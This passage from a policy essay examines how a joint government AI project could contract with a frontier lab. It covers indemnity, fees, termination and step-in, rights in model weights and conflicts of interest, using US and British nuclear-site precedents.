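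The clause also limits total reductions to the fee for the period, so an accident that costs $100 billion takes no more from the contractor than one that costs $1 billion. A contractor that could lose its whole fee has a reason to hide problems, and the clause deals with this unevenly. Failing to promptly report the loss of Top Secret information is by itself a first-degree failure, while failing to notify the department of a safety event is only third-degree. An AI contract should treat the two alike, since a lab that concealed a dangerous test result would do at least as much harm as one that was slow to report a leak.

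### Indemnity

The government indemnified DuPont at Hanford by letter, in a deal that also paid the company a one-dollar fee. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 put a similar protection into law. The Energy Department must indemnify contractors whose work could cause a nuclear accident. It pays legal costs and claims from the public up to a limit. Congress set the limit at $10 billion per accident in 2005, and it rises with inflation. For accidents outside the United States, the limit is $2 billion. The protection also covers subcontractors and suppliers, and it applies even if the contractor was grossly negligent. In 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

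Rocky Flats shows how the protection works in practice. In 1990 homeowners near the plant sued Rockwell and Dow Chemical, which had run it earlier. The parties agreed to a $375 million settlement in 2016 (Courthouse News, *$375 Million Settlement for Rocky Flats Nuke Plant*), and the Energy Department then repaid Dow's entire $131 million share. In 2014 the department had also agreed to pay $4.5 million of Boeing's legal fees (Nartker, 2014, *DOE Agrees to Pay Boeing $4.5 Million in Rocky Flats Legal Fees*). *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003), a history of the site, describes its contractors as "protected from most financial risks".

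The first argument for indemnity is that it helps the government recruit contractors. DuPont would not have built Hanford without it, and private insurers could not have priced the risk. Indemnity also protects victims. A company that exists only to run one laboratory owns very little, so without the government's promise injured people might win in court and collect nothing. Liability also can't deter a company beyond the point where it would go bankrupt, since a firm worth $5 billion has no more to lose from a $500 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one.

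Opponents answer that indemnity also removes liability for claims a firm could have paid. A $100 million claim wouldn't bankrupt Dow, but the threat of one might have made its managers more careful. Indemnity also removes the insurer, who would otherwise have inspected the plant and charged more for careless work. In 1988 Congress tried to restore some of that pressure. The department can now fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, and managers who knowingly break them can go to prison.

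I think both arguments are right, for losses of different sizes. Indemnity is necessary for catastrophes that no company could pay for, but it makes a company less careful to avoid losses it could absorb. A joint project could make the lab pay for damage up to a fixed amount and promise to cover the rest. The Price-Anderson Act already lets the Energy Department require contractors to carry some coverage of their own, though the department usually hasn't.

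Frontier labs could bear more liability than the typical laboratory operator because they have valuable commercial businesses. The parent company would have to guarantee the lab's share, because otherwise the lab could put the project in a subsidiary with no assets. The participating governments would have to agree in advance how to split the remaining liability and to cover victims in countries outside the project, since a misused or uncontrolled model could do damage anywhere.

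### What suits work whose danger is hard to measure

For the training itself, cost plus a fixed fee is the safest of the four types, because the lab would gain nothing by skipping a test or hurrying a run. The project could control spending by releasing money in stages and auditing the accounts, which would satisfy the rule about cost constraints without giving the lab a share of the savings. The safety tests should have their own budget, and the lab should have to return whatever it doesn't spend, so that it can't move the money to other work.

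A fixed fee would, however, give the lab little financial reason to work efficiently or to assign its best researchers to the project instead of its commercial products. The project could add an award based on conduct that outsiders can verify: running the agreed tests, giving independent testers access and reporting bad results promptly. It should avoid rewarding the lab for a low number of incidents, because the lab could reduce that number by looking less hard for them.

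The officials who set the award fee should not be the ones who want the model delivered. At Rocky Flats, the office that wanted production could veto the fee, but the safety office could not. A joint project could give the veto to its safety staff instead. It could also keep the clause that puts the whole fee at risk, but apply it mainly to concealment and skipped tests, which officials can establish before anyone gets hurt. Fixed prices and cost incentives would still suit the data center's buildings and power supply, where an inspector can check the result.

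## Termination, step-in and recompetition

A contractor that can lose at most a year's fee may still decide that a risk is worth taking, but losing the work would cost it more. Clients have four main ways to take work away, and a contract can provide for several of them. For example, a British public contract with the defense company Thales, published on Contracts Finder, has separate clauses for step-in, termination, staff transfer and the handover at the end of the contract.

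| Route | When the client can use it | What the contractor receives | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | Whenever ending the contract suits the client | Costs so far, winding-up costs and the share of the fee that matches the work done | Work stops on the date in the notice; settling the accounts can take a year or more |
| Termination for default | When the contractor fails to perform and does not put it right after a warning, usually of 10 days | Costs so far, and a fee only for work the client has accepted | Weeks, or years if the contractor sues |
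| Step-in | In an emergency, or after a failure that the contract defines | Usually its normal pay, minus what the client spends on doing the work | Hours or days to start; ends when the problem is fixed |
| Recompetition | When the contract's term ends | Its full fee until the last day | About a year for bidding and handover |

The termination entries follow the standard US clause for cost-reimbursement work. The Department of Energy's *Subpart 970.49—Termination of Contracts* requires that clause in every cost-reimbursement M&O contract.

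If a joint project ends a lab's contract for convenience when the work is 40% complete and the fixed fee is $500 million, the lab gets its costs and $200 million of the fee. It can't claim the other $300 million, because contractors generally cannot recover expected profits (Congressional Research Service, 2015). If the project instead ends the contract for default before accepting a model, the lab may get no fee at all. But if a court finds that the lab was not in default, it will typically treat the termination as one for convenience, and the lab gets its $200 million. A client that wrongly terminates for default therefore pays about as much as one that terminates for convenience.

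The law firm Vinson & Elkins (2022) points out that the contractor has no right to leave that matches the government's right to terminate. Courts read the government's right into contracts that omit it. Under FAR's *Subpart 49.1*, officials can also terminate only part of a contract, which is an easier threat to carry out. For example, a joint project could move safety testing to another firm and leave training with the lab.

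### Two changes of operator at Los Alamos

In December 2005 the Energy Department ended the University of California's 62 years as sole operator of Los Alamos. According to APS (2006), the American Physical Society's newsletter, the department blamed safety, security and financial problems, though some people at the laboratory thought it had exaggerated them. The department chose a consortium of the university, the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms to take over. Physics Today's *LANL has new boss* (2006) reported that Bechtel would handle daily management while the university kept the science programs. The new director came from Livermore, which the university also ran.

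Under the government's *Integrated Execution Plan for Contract Transition*, the consortium, Los Alamos National Security, would take full responsibility on 1 June 2006, less than six months after winning the contract, and work would continue without a break. The employees moved to its payroll, and much of their pension money moved with them. Los Alamos National Security told its members that, at the end of 2006, the university's retirement plan owed its own plan $1.4 billion.

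The consortium could earn up to $548 million over seven years. Per year, that was about nine times the fee of the university, which received $5.8 million for its last eight months, according to NNSA's *FY2006 Appraisal of The University of California and Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The public also learned less about the results, because the consortium stopped releasing its performance reports from 2009, citing proprietary information, according to APS's *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore*.

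The consortium's contract had options that could have kept it at Los Alamos until 2026, Exchange Monitor reported. NNSA put the work out to bid again after the ruptured waste drum and other safety failures. It requested proposals in October 2017 (NNSA, *Solicitation, Offer and Award*) and announced in June 2018 that it had chosen Triad, the present operator (NNSA 2018). Triad took over on 1 November after a four-month, fixed-price handover.

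*Los Alamos National Laboratory Management Transition Begins* (Ambrose, 2018) reports that Triad brought in a new director and a new head of operations from other national laboratories but kept the heads of the weapons and science programs. Most of the laboratory's roughly 12,000 employees simply got a new employer. The new director, Thom Mason, said that replacing everything would have risked disrupting the mission.

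The university was a partner in both successors, so dismissal was a milder penalty than it sounds. Changing operators did not end the safety problems, and Triad later lost part of its own fee because of them.

### Britain takes back two nuclear operators

The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, owns Sellafield, Britain's largest and most hazardous nuclear site. From 2008 a consortium of three engineering companies, Nuclear Management Partners, owned the shares of Sellafield Limited, which held the site's license and employed its roughly 10,000 workers. The shares would return to the Authority whenever the agreement ended, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the Sellafield site* (2015). The Authority could therefore replace the management without moving workers to a new employer.

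The agreement let the Authority terminate for convenience at any time. In September 2013 the Authority extended it for five years, acknowledging that performance had been worse than expected but considering the extension its best available option. A parliamentary committee then asked the Authority to make sure its alternatives were good enough for it to end the contract if necessary. In 2014 the Authority compared three options in detail: keeping the consortium, hiring another, or owning Sellafield Limited itself and buying in expertise. Public ownership scored best on every criterion, and ministers approved it in January 2015.

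In *Nuclear Management Partners*, energy minister Hancock (2015) put the cost of ending the contract at about £430,000 plus interest, roughly 1% of the average annual fee. Few people had to leave, because the consortium filled only the equivalent of 14 full-time executive posts. The Authority planned to give a year's notice, take back the shares in March 2016 and replace the consortium's staff over the following six months.

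Ed Davey, the energy secretary, told Parliament that the consortium's performance had improved and was not the reason for the change (Parallel Parliament, 2015). He blamed the contracting model, because officials could specify the work at simpler sites such as Dounreay, in Scotland, but nobody knew enough about the waste at Sellafield to write a good contract. The Authority later dropped the model at its other sites too. It ended its contract for the 12 Magnox sites nine years early, after a court found that it had chosen the wrong bidder. The Authority gave two years' notice, according to the National Audit Office (2020), and estimated that it paid £20 million for an early and orderly exit.

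The National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024) reported that taking the sites back saves the Authority about £170 million a year in fees and indemnities. The auditors found much less improvement in the work itself. Sellafield had begun removing waste from all four of its most dangerous old stores, and most of its newer projects were on plan. But it expected to finish emptying three of the stores 6 to 13 years later than it had estimated in 2018, and four older projects would cost £1.15 billion more than forecast. The head of the audit office said he could not yet conclude that Sellafield was achieving value for money, though nobody can tell how the consortium would have done with the same waste.

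The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, changed hands in much the same way. Contractors had run it since 1993, and from 1999 a consortium led by Lockheed Martin did so under a 25-year contract. In July 2019 the defense ministry invoked a clause that let it consider other arrangements, and in November 2020 the defense secretary, Wallace (2020), announced that the ministry would own AWE directly. A ministerial statement confirmed that the change took effect on 1 July 2021 (Parallel Parliament, 2021).

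*No Go for GOCO*, from the defense think tank RUSI, attributes the decision to late and expensive construction projects and to safety failures, one of which had led to a £1 million fine. The ministry had first tried to fix the problem by renegotiating the contract in 2016 to improve the incentives, but auditors found the new terms unsuitable for long, complex building work.

The consortium lost a profitable business. Serco, which owned 24.5% of it, expected about £17 million in profit from AWE that year (Serco 2020), which implies around £69 million for all three owners. London South East reported that Serco's shares fell 13% after the announcement. In its first nine months under public ownership, AWE earned a fee of only £2.3 million, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 31 March 2022* (2023). The Ministry of Defence told Parliament that it paid £63 million toward the pension deficit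 and took back the risks that the contract had passed to industry.

AWE kept its workforce and nuclear licenses, and the ministry had always owned the sites. A new chair and board took over the oversight that the shareholders had provided, according to *Atomic Weapons Establishment* by UKGI, the body that manages the government's company holdings. In March 2025 the regulator returned the main site to routine supervision after more than ten years of closer attention. However, AWE scored 63% for its order book and 62% for equipment availability, both against targets of 85%, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 31 March 2025* (2026).

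RUSI's analysts had warned that the ministry lacked nuclear expertise and relied on specialists on loan from AWE. Changing AWE's owner could not give the ministry that expertise. A joint project that dismissed its lab because it could not judge the lab's work would have the same trouble with the next lab.

### Why a threat needs a successor

At all three sites the government owned the plant and the workers stayed, so the old operator took little with it when it left. The workers had reason to stay, because Los Alamos and Sellafield are remote and few other employers there want people who can handle plutonium.

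A client without those advantages faces what economists call hold-up. Once it depends on a contractor, the contractor can demand more money or resist an instruction, and the client will give in as long as doing so costs less than switching. If *S* is the cost of installing a successor, *t* the number of months it takes and *d* the cost of each month's delay, the contractor can demand up to *S* + *d* × *t* before the client prefers to replace it.

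Suppose that replacing a lab costs a joint project $1 billion and takes 15 months, and that each month of delay costs another $400 million. The lab could then demand up to $7 billion to stay. If preparation cut the switch to three months, the most the lab could demand would fall by $4.8 billion, to $2.2 billion. A project that saw a one-in-four chance of such a demand could therefore justify spending up to $1.2 billion in advance on preparation.

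Under this argument, the price of terminating the contract matters much less than whether a successor is available. The Sellafield case supports this, since leaving was as cheap in 2013 as in 2015, but the Authority left only once it had an alternative ready.

Replacing the contractor would also become harder each year if the joint project banned other large training runs, as Forethought proposes, because rival labs would gradually lose practice at the largest scale.

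### What a frontier lab could hand over

No government has yet moved a frontier lab's work to another operator, so the times below are rough estimates that assume the project has made no preparations.

| Asset | Who holds it now | Can the lab hand it over? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The lab, on its own or rented servers | Yes, by copying them | Hours or days |
| Training code | The lab | Yes, but it depends on the lab's internal tools and its particular computers | Days to copy; one to three months to run reliably elsewhere |
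| Data | The lab, partly under license | Mostly, though some licenses and privacy rules restrict transfer | Days or weeks to copy; months to renegotiate licenses |
| Computers | Largely cloud companies and other landlords | Only if the owners agree to transfer the leases | Weeks with consent; one to three years to build replacements |
| Staff | The lab employs them, but they can resign | Only if they accept the new employer | Three to six months |
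| Know-how | The staff, with some of it in records | Partly | Six months to more than a year |

The weights and a little code are the easiest assets to move. With them, the project could keep using the current model, but it would struggle to train the next one. A dismissed lab could therefore count on the project needing its people, although the project could credibly threaten to take the model.

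Researchers at a frontier lab also have much less reason to accept a new employer than workers at Sellafield did. Rival companies want to hire them, and California, where several labs are based, does not enforce clauses that would stop them from joining a competitor. Much of their pay is in company shares, so a successor would have to match the shares they gave up as well as their salaries.

Delay also does more harm in AI. The four-month handover at Los Alamos was short compared with the life of a warhead, but a handover that long would take up much of the life of a frontier model. The handover could be shorter if a model can do a large part of AI research, because some of the know-how would move with the weights and the project would need fewer of the lab's staff.

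### Terms that would make replacement possible

The cheapest way for the project to prepare for termination is to hold its own copy of the weights and code from the first saved version onward. The lab would add each new version as it worked, so that it could not withhold them in a dispute. Legal ownership of the copies is a separate matter. Storage would cost very little compared with training, but the project would have to guard a second copy against theft. The lab would also be giving the project trade secrets that a rival could learn if it later took over the work.

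Escrow would reduce that worry. An independent custodian would hold the copy and release it only after an agreed event, such as the lab's bankruptcy or its refusal to continue. A dispute over whether the event had happened could still delay the release for months. Code that nobody has tried to run may also not work, so the project would have to pay a cleared team to rebuild the training system from the deposit regularly, perhaps twice a year.

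A second contractor would help most with know-how. It could train smaller models on the same code, review the main lab's work and be ready to take over. A standby team funded at 10 percent of a $10 billion program would cost $1 billion, close to the $1.2 billion that preparation was worth in the hold-up example. But more people would know the most dangerous methods, and the standby lab would have even more reason than an ordinary rival reviewer to find fault with the main lab's work.

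If the project owned the data centers, it could replace the lab and keep the site, as the Energy Department did when it replaced the operators at Los Alamos. But it would have to pay tens of billions of dollars before training began and would be left with chips that go out of date within a few years. A cheaper option would be for the project to sign the leases itself and let the lab use the computers, or to have the lab's leases include a clause that transfers them to the project on request.

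The contract could require any successor to offer all staff jobs on equal terms, and require the dismissed lab to release them from their obligations and keep them at work during the handover. The project would have to buy out their unvested shares, which would cost much more per person than transferring pensions did at Los Alamos, and some staff would still leave.

In a stronger version, modelled on Sellafield, the lab could put its project work in a subsidiary that employed the researchers, and the shares would pass to the project when the contract ended. Changing the management would then be quick and simple. But the lab would risk losing the whole team at once, so it might accept this only for a few hundred people.

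Step-in would use the same preparations for shorter periods. If officials suspected a security breach during a training run, the standby team could take over the controls for a week while the officials investigated, and the lab's engineers would stay on site. The parties would have to rehearse the takeover, because a failed one could ruin an expensive run, and the contract would have to say who pays if the suspicion proved wrong.

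### Protecting the lab from its client

These terms would also make it easier for the client to mistreat the lab. Once the project had the weights, the code and a trained successor, it could demand a lower fee, order the lab to skip a safety test or dismiss it as soon as the model was finished. US contract law offers the lab little protection. The government can generally end a contract for convenience without breaching it. A contractor can claim that the decision was made in bad faith, but courts presume that officials act honestly, and such claims rarely succeed. A government can also punish a firm outside the contract, as the Pentagon did when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

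The lab has some protection because the client will need other contractors later, and other labs would watch how the client treated the first one. This protection is weak when the client is the only lawful buyer and expects the current model to be the last one it needs.

A termination payment would make it more expensive to abuse the right to terminate, but it would also make a justified threat to terminate less credible. The payment at Sellafield, about £430,000, gave the consortium almost no protection. A better design would link the payment to what the lab had lost by taking the work, such as commercial products it had delayed, and cancel it for serious misconduct. An independent panel could decide within a few weeks whether the misconduct had happened, while a temporary step-in kept the work safe.

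The lab also needs a right to resign, like DuPont's right to leave Hanford nine months after the war. An unrestricted right would let it hold up the project in the middle of a training run. The contract could let the lab resign only between runs, or at any time if the client ordered it to break an agreed safety rule.

The governments in a joint project could restrain one another if dismissing a lab required a broad vote. Because Forethought's draft treaty makes it easier to dismiss a lab than to hire one, the project could be left with no operator. The members could avoid this by approving the standby contractor at the start and requiring the same majority to dismiss a lab as to hire one. They would still need a faster procedure for emergencies. For example, a director could order a step-in without a vote, as long as control returned to the lab after 30 days unless the members voted to dismiss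 it.

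## Ownership of models, code and data made under contract

A project with its own copy of the weights can keep running the model after it dismisses the lab. The contract still has to settle whether the project may give that copy to a successor, share it among member governments or stop the lab from selling the same model. US law already has several answers. A training run can produce both inventions and data, and Fletcher explains in *US Government Rights in Technical Data, Software and Subject Inventions* that government contracts distinguish sharply between the two, with software counted as data.

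### Patents and march-in rights

Federal agencies used to keep the patents on inventions they paid for. According to *Should the DoD Go Marching In* (2024), the National Institutes of Health made drug companies sign agreements in the 1960s that limited their ability to patent new uses of compounds. Policymakers came to fear that companies would not invest in inventions they could not own. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 therefore let universities, other nonprofits and small firms keep title to inventions they made with federal money.

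A 1987 executive order extended the policy to contractors of any size, as Foley & Lardner's *Government Contracts Protecting Intellectual Property* (2024) explains. For large firms the policy rests on procurement regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property and Technical Data in DOD Acquisitions*, and an administration can change those more easily than a statute.

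In return, the contractor gives the government a free license to use the invention. It also accepts march-in rights, which let the funding agency require the patent owner to license the invention to others. The agency can do this if the owner isn't bringing the invention into use, if health or safety needs are going unmet, if the owner isn't meeting federal requirements for public use, or if a licensee has broken the rule favoring American manufacture. Separately, the government can take the patent when a contractor fails to report an invention or claim title in time.

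On 8 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use march-in rights against Harvard University. No agency had used these rights in more than 40 years, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. Harvard was accused of reporting inventions late, neglecting the preference for American industry and doing too little to bring inventions into use, according to Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited*. MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* notes that Lutnick's letter invoked the government's power to license some patents to third parties and its power to take title to others. Higher Ed Dive reported that the patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

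According to the American Institute of Physics, the administration had also left in place a Biden-era draft that would let agencies march in over an unreasonable price. By October 2026, defenders of the Bayh-Dole Act were instead arguing against replacing it with something like a government-run venture fund (Allen 2026, *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*). A lab signing a contract now cannot safely assume that agencies will keep leaving contractors' patents alone.

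Patents matter less to a frontier lab than to a drug company. *IP in Government Contracting* (Wulf, 2023) describes a patent as a partial right to exclude others in exchange for public disclosure, and labs prefer to keep their training methods secret. But the Act covers any invention that may be patentable, even if no one applies for a patent, so a lab that invented a better training method with project money would have to report it to the agency or risk losing title to it.

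### Data rights depend on who paid

With software and technical data, the company normally owns what it creates, and the government gets a license that is broader the more of the development it paid for. Defense contracting officers have used the current version of these rules since February 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. (The Department of War is the Defense Department's new name.)

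| Who paid for development | Government's license | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Government only | Unlimited rights | Use it, publish it or give it to anyone for any purpose |
| Both | Government-purpose rights, usually for five years, then unlimited rights | Use it freely inside government; give it to others only for government work |
| Contractor only | Limited rights (technical data) or restricted rights (software) | Use it inside government, with few exceptions; run restricted software on one computer at a time |
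| Contractor only, and the software is on sale to the public | The seller's ordinary license | Whatever that license allows |

The five-year period is negotiable and starts when the parties sign the contract. If a model took two years to train, the lab would have three years left before the government could give the model to the lab's competitors.

Under the accounting rules, development costs that a company charges to its overhead count as private money, even though government contracts may help pay that overhead. Overruns on a fixed-price contract don't count at all, so a lab that agreed to train a model for $1 billion and spent $1.4 billion would gain no extra rights for its own $400 million. The government can also acquire rights in software it never takes delivery of, according to Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights*, so a lab has to be able to trace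 whose money paid for each piece of code.

Congress may shift the balance further. According to Defense Daily, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would make government-purpose rights the default for data and software delivered with noncommercial products and require contractors to justify any tighter restriction. The House version would also widen the military's access to technical data (Robertson, 2026, *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*). The question was still contentious in late October, when *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) contrasted the military's need for data with the industry's fear of losing revenue and control.

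The definition of "government purpose" is wide enough to help a project with several governments. It includes cooperative agreements with multinational defense organizations and transfers to foreign governments, so the US government could pass a model to its partners. But the partners would hold no rights of their own and would have to trust the US government to share, unless the project had its own legal identity and took the license in its own name.

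### The Energy Department and other transactions

The Energy Department claims more rights in its contractors' work than the Pentagon does, because it needs its laboratories to keep running when the operator changes. Under its *Subpart 970.27—Patents, Data, and Copyrights*, a nonprofit or small firm that runs a laboratory can keep the patents on inventions it makes under the contract, but a large company has to assign them to the government unless the department grants a waiver. At sites dedicated to weapons or naval propulsion, the government takes title to them regardless of who the operator is.

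The government also owns all data first produced under the contract, though the operator may use that data for private purposes if security and patent terms allow. The operator licenses the government to use every invention built into the facility, including those it made before the contract. A frontier lab that installed its own training system in a government data center would therefore license that system to the government for as long as the data center used it.

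Neither set of rules applies by default when an agency uses an other transaction agreement, a type of US agreement for research or prototypes that is exempt from most procurement rules. Wulf notes that Bayh-Dole does not cover these agreements, and The Government Contractor quotes the Pentagon as calling most of their terms "fully negotiable". In practice, the parties settle rights project by project, and the vendor keeps what it developed beforehand, according to NSTXL's *How Are IP and Data Rights Handled Under the OTA*.

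The advocacy group KEI (2020) objected that two US health agencies had used this freedom to narrow march-in rights and the government's data rights. It was especially concerned about Covid-19 research, where the terms of the agreements were unknown. The freedom helps whichever side needs the deal less, which is now usually the frontier lab. Forethought's proposed ban on rival training runs would give the project the advantage.

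### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information even without a contract. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on using that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. The Department of Energy calls this Restricted Data. It is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and whoever paid, so lawyers call it "born classified". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, a history by Arvin Quist, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes to set up a program of this kind.

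In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had drawn on unclassified sources. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, government lawyers argued that it would not matter if some of the secrets were Morland's "original work product". A judge blocked the article for about six months, until other publications printed similar information and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ever ruled on the government's argument.

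The US has no such statute for AI. Under the ordinary classification system, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model that a lab trains for a US-led project meets that definition, unlike one it trains for commercial customers. Signing the contract would therefore let the government classify the model, which could restrict the lab more than any ownership clause.

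A born-secret law for AI would make ownership nearly irrelevant, since a lab could own a model that it could not sell or discuss. It would also be harder to enforce than the nuclear law, because few companies need to know how to design a bomb, but many train AI models for ordinary business and could discover a restricted method on their own.

### Software, data or neither

The standard clauses rely on a clear distinction between software and data. The Department of Defense's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025) defines a computer program as a set of instructions, rules or routines that can make a computer perform a specific operation. Software also includes algorithms, formulae and related material that would let someone recreate the program. It does not include databases, which are collections of recorded data that a computer can process.

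Model weights partly fit the definitions of software, database and technical data. They determine what the model does, and nobody could recreate it without them, which suggests they are software. But they are a table of numbers that does nothing until an ordinary program reads it, which suggests they are a database. They could also count as technical data, which means recorded information of a scientific or technical nature. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) concludes that weights fit these categories with difficulty and sometimes not at all.

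Whether model weights count as software or technical data matters most when the lab paid to develop the model. If they are software, the government may run them on one computer at a time, which makes little sense for a model spread over many chips. If they are technical data, the government may copy and use them throughout its agencies but generally can't give them to another contractor. If the government paid for all the development, it gets unlimited rights either way.

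Unlimited rights are especially dangerous when they cover model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and no person chose the numbers that make up the weights, so a lab relies mainly on trade secret law, which protects information only while it stays secret. A government with unlimited rights could lawfully publish the weights, which would end the lab's protection and make the model available to everyone.

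The defense rules let the parties negotiate a special license, so a contract can avoid the question by listing each side's rights in the weights, including every saved version. A 2025 law tells the intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms for AI on technical data rights, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The General Services Administration has proposed a clause under which contractors would keep their base models and the government would own its data and anything derived from it, as Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains.

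### One model under four regimes

Lawyers distinguish background property, which a company brings to the work, from project property, which it makes with the client's money. The defense rules separate the two at the smallest practicable unit, such as a single subroutine. Code divides fairly well this way, but weights usually don't, because further training adjusts numbers throughout the file. Engineers can freeze the original weights and put all the changes in a small add-on file, but a project seeking the best possible model would probably not accept that limit.

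Suppose a lab has spent $4 billion of its own money on a pretrained model. A joint project pays the lab $1 billion to train the model further on computers the project owns. During the work, the lab's researchers invent a method that halves the cost of such training, and the lab later uses the method in a commercial product.

| Regime | Original model | Further-trained model | New method | Commercial product |
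|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard defense contract | Lab owns it; government gets the ordinary commercial license, or restricted rights if it was never for sale | Lab owns it; government's license is uncertain | Lab can keep the patent; government gets a free license, march-in rights and unlimited rights in the code | Allowed, but the government may give the code to rivals |
| Energy Department laboratory contract | Lab owns it; government gets a license because the work used it | Government owns it; lab may use it if security rules allow | Government owns the patent unless it grants a waiver | Usually allowed, but the government may license rivals |
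| Other transaction agreement | Lab normally keeps it | As negotiated | As negotiated | As negotiated |
| A law like the Atomic Energy Act | Lab owns it but can't release anything the law covers | Secret, whoever owns it | Secret, whoever invented it | Illegal without government permission |

The uncertain entry in the first row concerns rights worth billions of dollars. The lab could argue that the further-trained model is still its commercial product with minor changes, so the government gets only the ordinary license, but $1 billion of training is hard to call minor. The government could answer that private and public money produced a single file, which would give it government-purpose rights in the whole model, including what the lab's $4 billion paid for, and unlimited rights after five years. It could go further and claim that the new weights came entirely from the project's $1 billion,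 which would give it unlimited rights at once. The National Law Review article warns contractors about both claims and finds no clear regulatory answer to either. A sensible lab would settle the point before signing the standard clauses.

The defense test looks at costs that the contractor charges to the government. If the project owns the computers and lends them to the lab free, the test leaves out the machine time, which can be the largest cost of training. A lab that paid its own researchers could then claim, on a literal reading, that it had developed the model entirely at private expense. The contract should put a price on the machine time and count it as public money.

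Under an Energy Department contract, the lab could still use the method to build its product, but it would lose exclusive rights to it. According to the National Academies, federal contractors typically keep a paid-up license to inventions that the government patents, and can keep using the data they produced. The lab could not stop the government from licensing the method to competitors.

The lab could also train its commercial model on the project model's answers. This technique, called distillation, transfers much of a model's ability without copying its weights. The defense clause on derivative software preserves the government's rights only in the unchanged parts of the original, and a distilled model contains none. A joint project would need a separate term on how the lab may use the model's outputs.

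### What the staff remember

Data rights apply to recorded information, but much of what a lab learns from a training run is never written down, such as which settings failed, how large a run has to be before a method works, and which warning signs turned out to be harmless. Trade secret law can stop an employee from passing on a specific secret, but it doesn't cover general skill. A researcher who spent a year on the project and then returned to the lab's commercial team could use that skill to improve its products without breaking any ownership clause.

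The Energy Department's rules limit one such use. An operator's employees may not help it or its parent company bid for similar commercial work until they have been off the government contract for a period the department sets. A firewall between government and commercial staff would go further but would burden the lab more.

The project could also try to acquire the know-how instead of containing it. The defense rules give the government unlimited rights in studies and test data when the contract specified that work, so the project could order a written record of every run, including failed ones. Records would capture only part of what the staff know. The Department of Defense's *Part 227* includes guidance on helping foreign firms make American equipment. It lists know-how and trained personnel separately from patents and data, and treats both as things the original firm will charge for.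 A joint project could likewise pay its lab to train the standby contractor's staff.

### Dividing the rights

| Option | What the project controls | Why a lab might take part |
|---|---|---|
| Project owns everything | Use, release and transfer of the model | Its fee, and a larger training run than it could afford |
| Lab owns, project gets a broad license | Its own use, and transfer to a successor | It keeps a product it can sell |
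| Joint ownership | Depends on whether each owner needs the others' consent | It keeps a share, which is worth less if others can use the model freely |
| Timed release | Everything until a set date or event | It gets commercial rights later |

Full project ownership, which Forethought's draft adopts, gives the project the clearest control over the model. But unlike DuPont, a frontier lab would give up its main product, so it would ask for a much larger fee or keep its best methods out of the work.

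Letting labs keep ownership would make them easier to recruit. C4IP (2025), a coalition that lobbies for strong intellectual property rights, argues that companies can risk money on bringing research institutions' inventions to market because the institutions own them. This argument fits a new drug better than a frontier model, because a drug may need years of private investment after the public money stops, whereas a finished model can go on sale within weeks. If the lab kept ownership, even a broad license would only let the project use a model, not stop the lab from releasing a dangerous one.

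The effect of joint ownership depends on national law. Each co-owner of a US patent may use the invention without the others' consent and without sharing the proceeds. A co-owner of a British patent needs the others' consent to license it. The contract could require every owner's consent for each release, but then any one of nine governments, or the lab, could block a release.

Timed release could work if the project reversed the defense rules, under which the government's rights widen over time. The project would start with exclusive rights, and the lab would gain commercial rights after a fixed period or a safety review. But frontier models go out of date so quickly that even a year's delay would leave the lab with little to sell.

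Both parties could benefit more from a contract that treated each asset differently. The lab would keep its background property and license it irrevocably for the project's work, including work by a successor. The project would own the further-trained weights and control every copy. The lab would own new methods, subject to a free license for the project, and could use each one commercially once the project's safety staff had cleared it. The project would then control the assets that could do the most harm if leaked or released too early, and the lab would still benefit commercially. The hardest cases would be methods that speed up AI research itself, because they would be both the most valuable to the lab and the most dangerous to release.

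## Conflicts of interest and commercial sales by contractors

A lab that can use a joint project's methods in its own products relies on the same researchers, ideas and computers for both its contract work and its commercial sales. Its commercial interests could bias the advice it gives the project, and what it learns on the project could give it an advantage over rivals. US procurement officials call either problem an organizational conflict of interest.

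### Three conflicts and their remedies

Lawyers divide these conflicts into three types. The division comes from a 1995 GAO decision about a health contract, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*.

| Conflict | What goes wrong | How it could arise with an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | Government work gives a contractor information that its rivals for another contract lack | The lab sees a rival's confidential plans while helping the project review them |
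| Biased ground rules | A contractor helps write the requirements for a contract it will compete for | The lab drafts the specification for the next training run and then bids on it |
| Impaired objectivity | A contractor has a stake in a judgment it gives the government | The lab grades the safety of its own model |

The Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025), a proposed rule, describes how officials can address these conflicts. They can avoid a conflict, for example by taking advice from several contractors or disqualifying a bidder. They can let a contractor do the current job but ban it from certain later ones. They can also reduce the risk with a firewall, which stops information from passing between parts of a company, or by giving the sensitive part of the work to a subcontractor with no stake in it. If one bidder has seen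 useful information, officials can give it to all the others.

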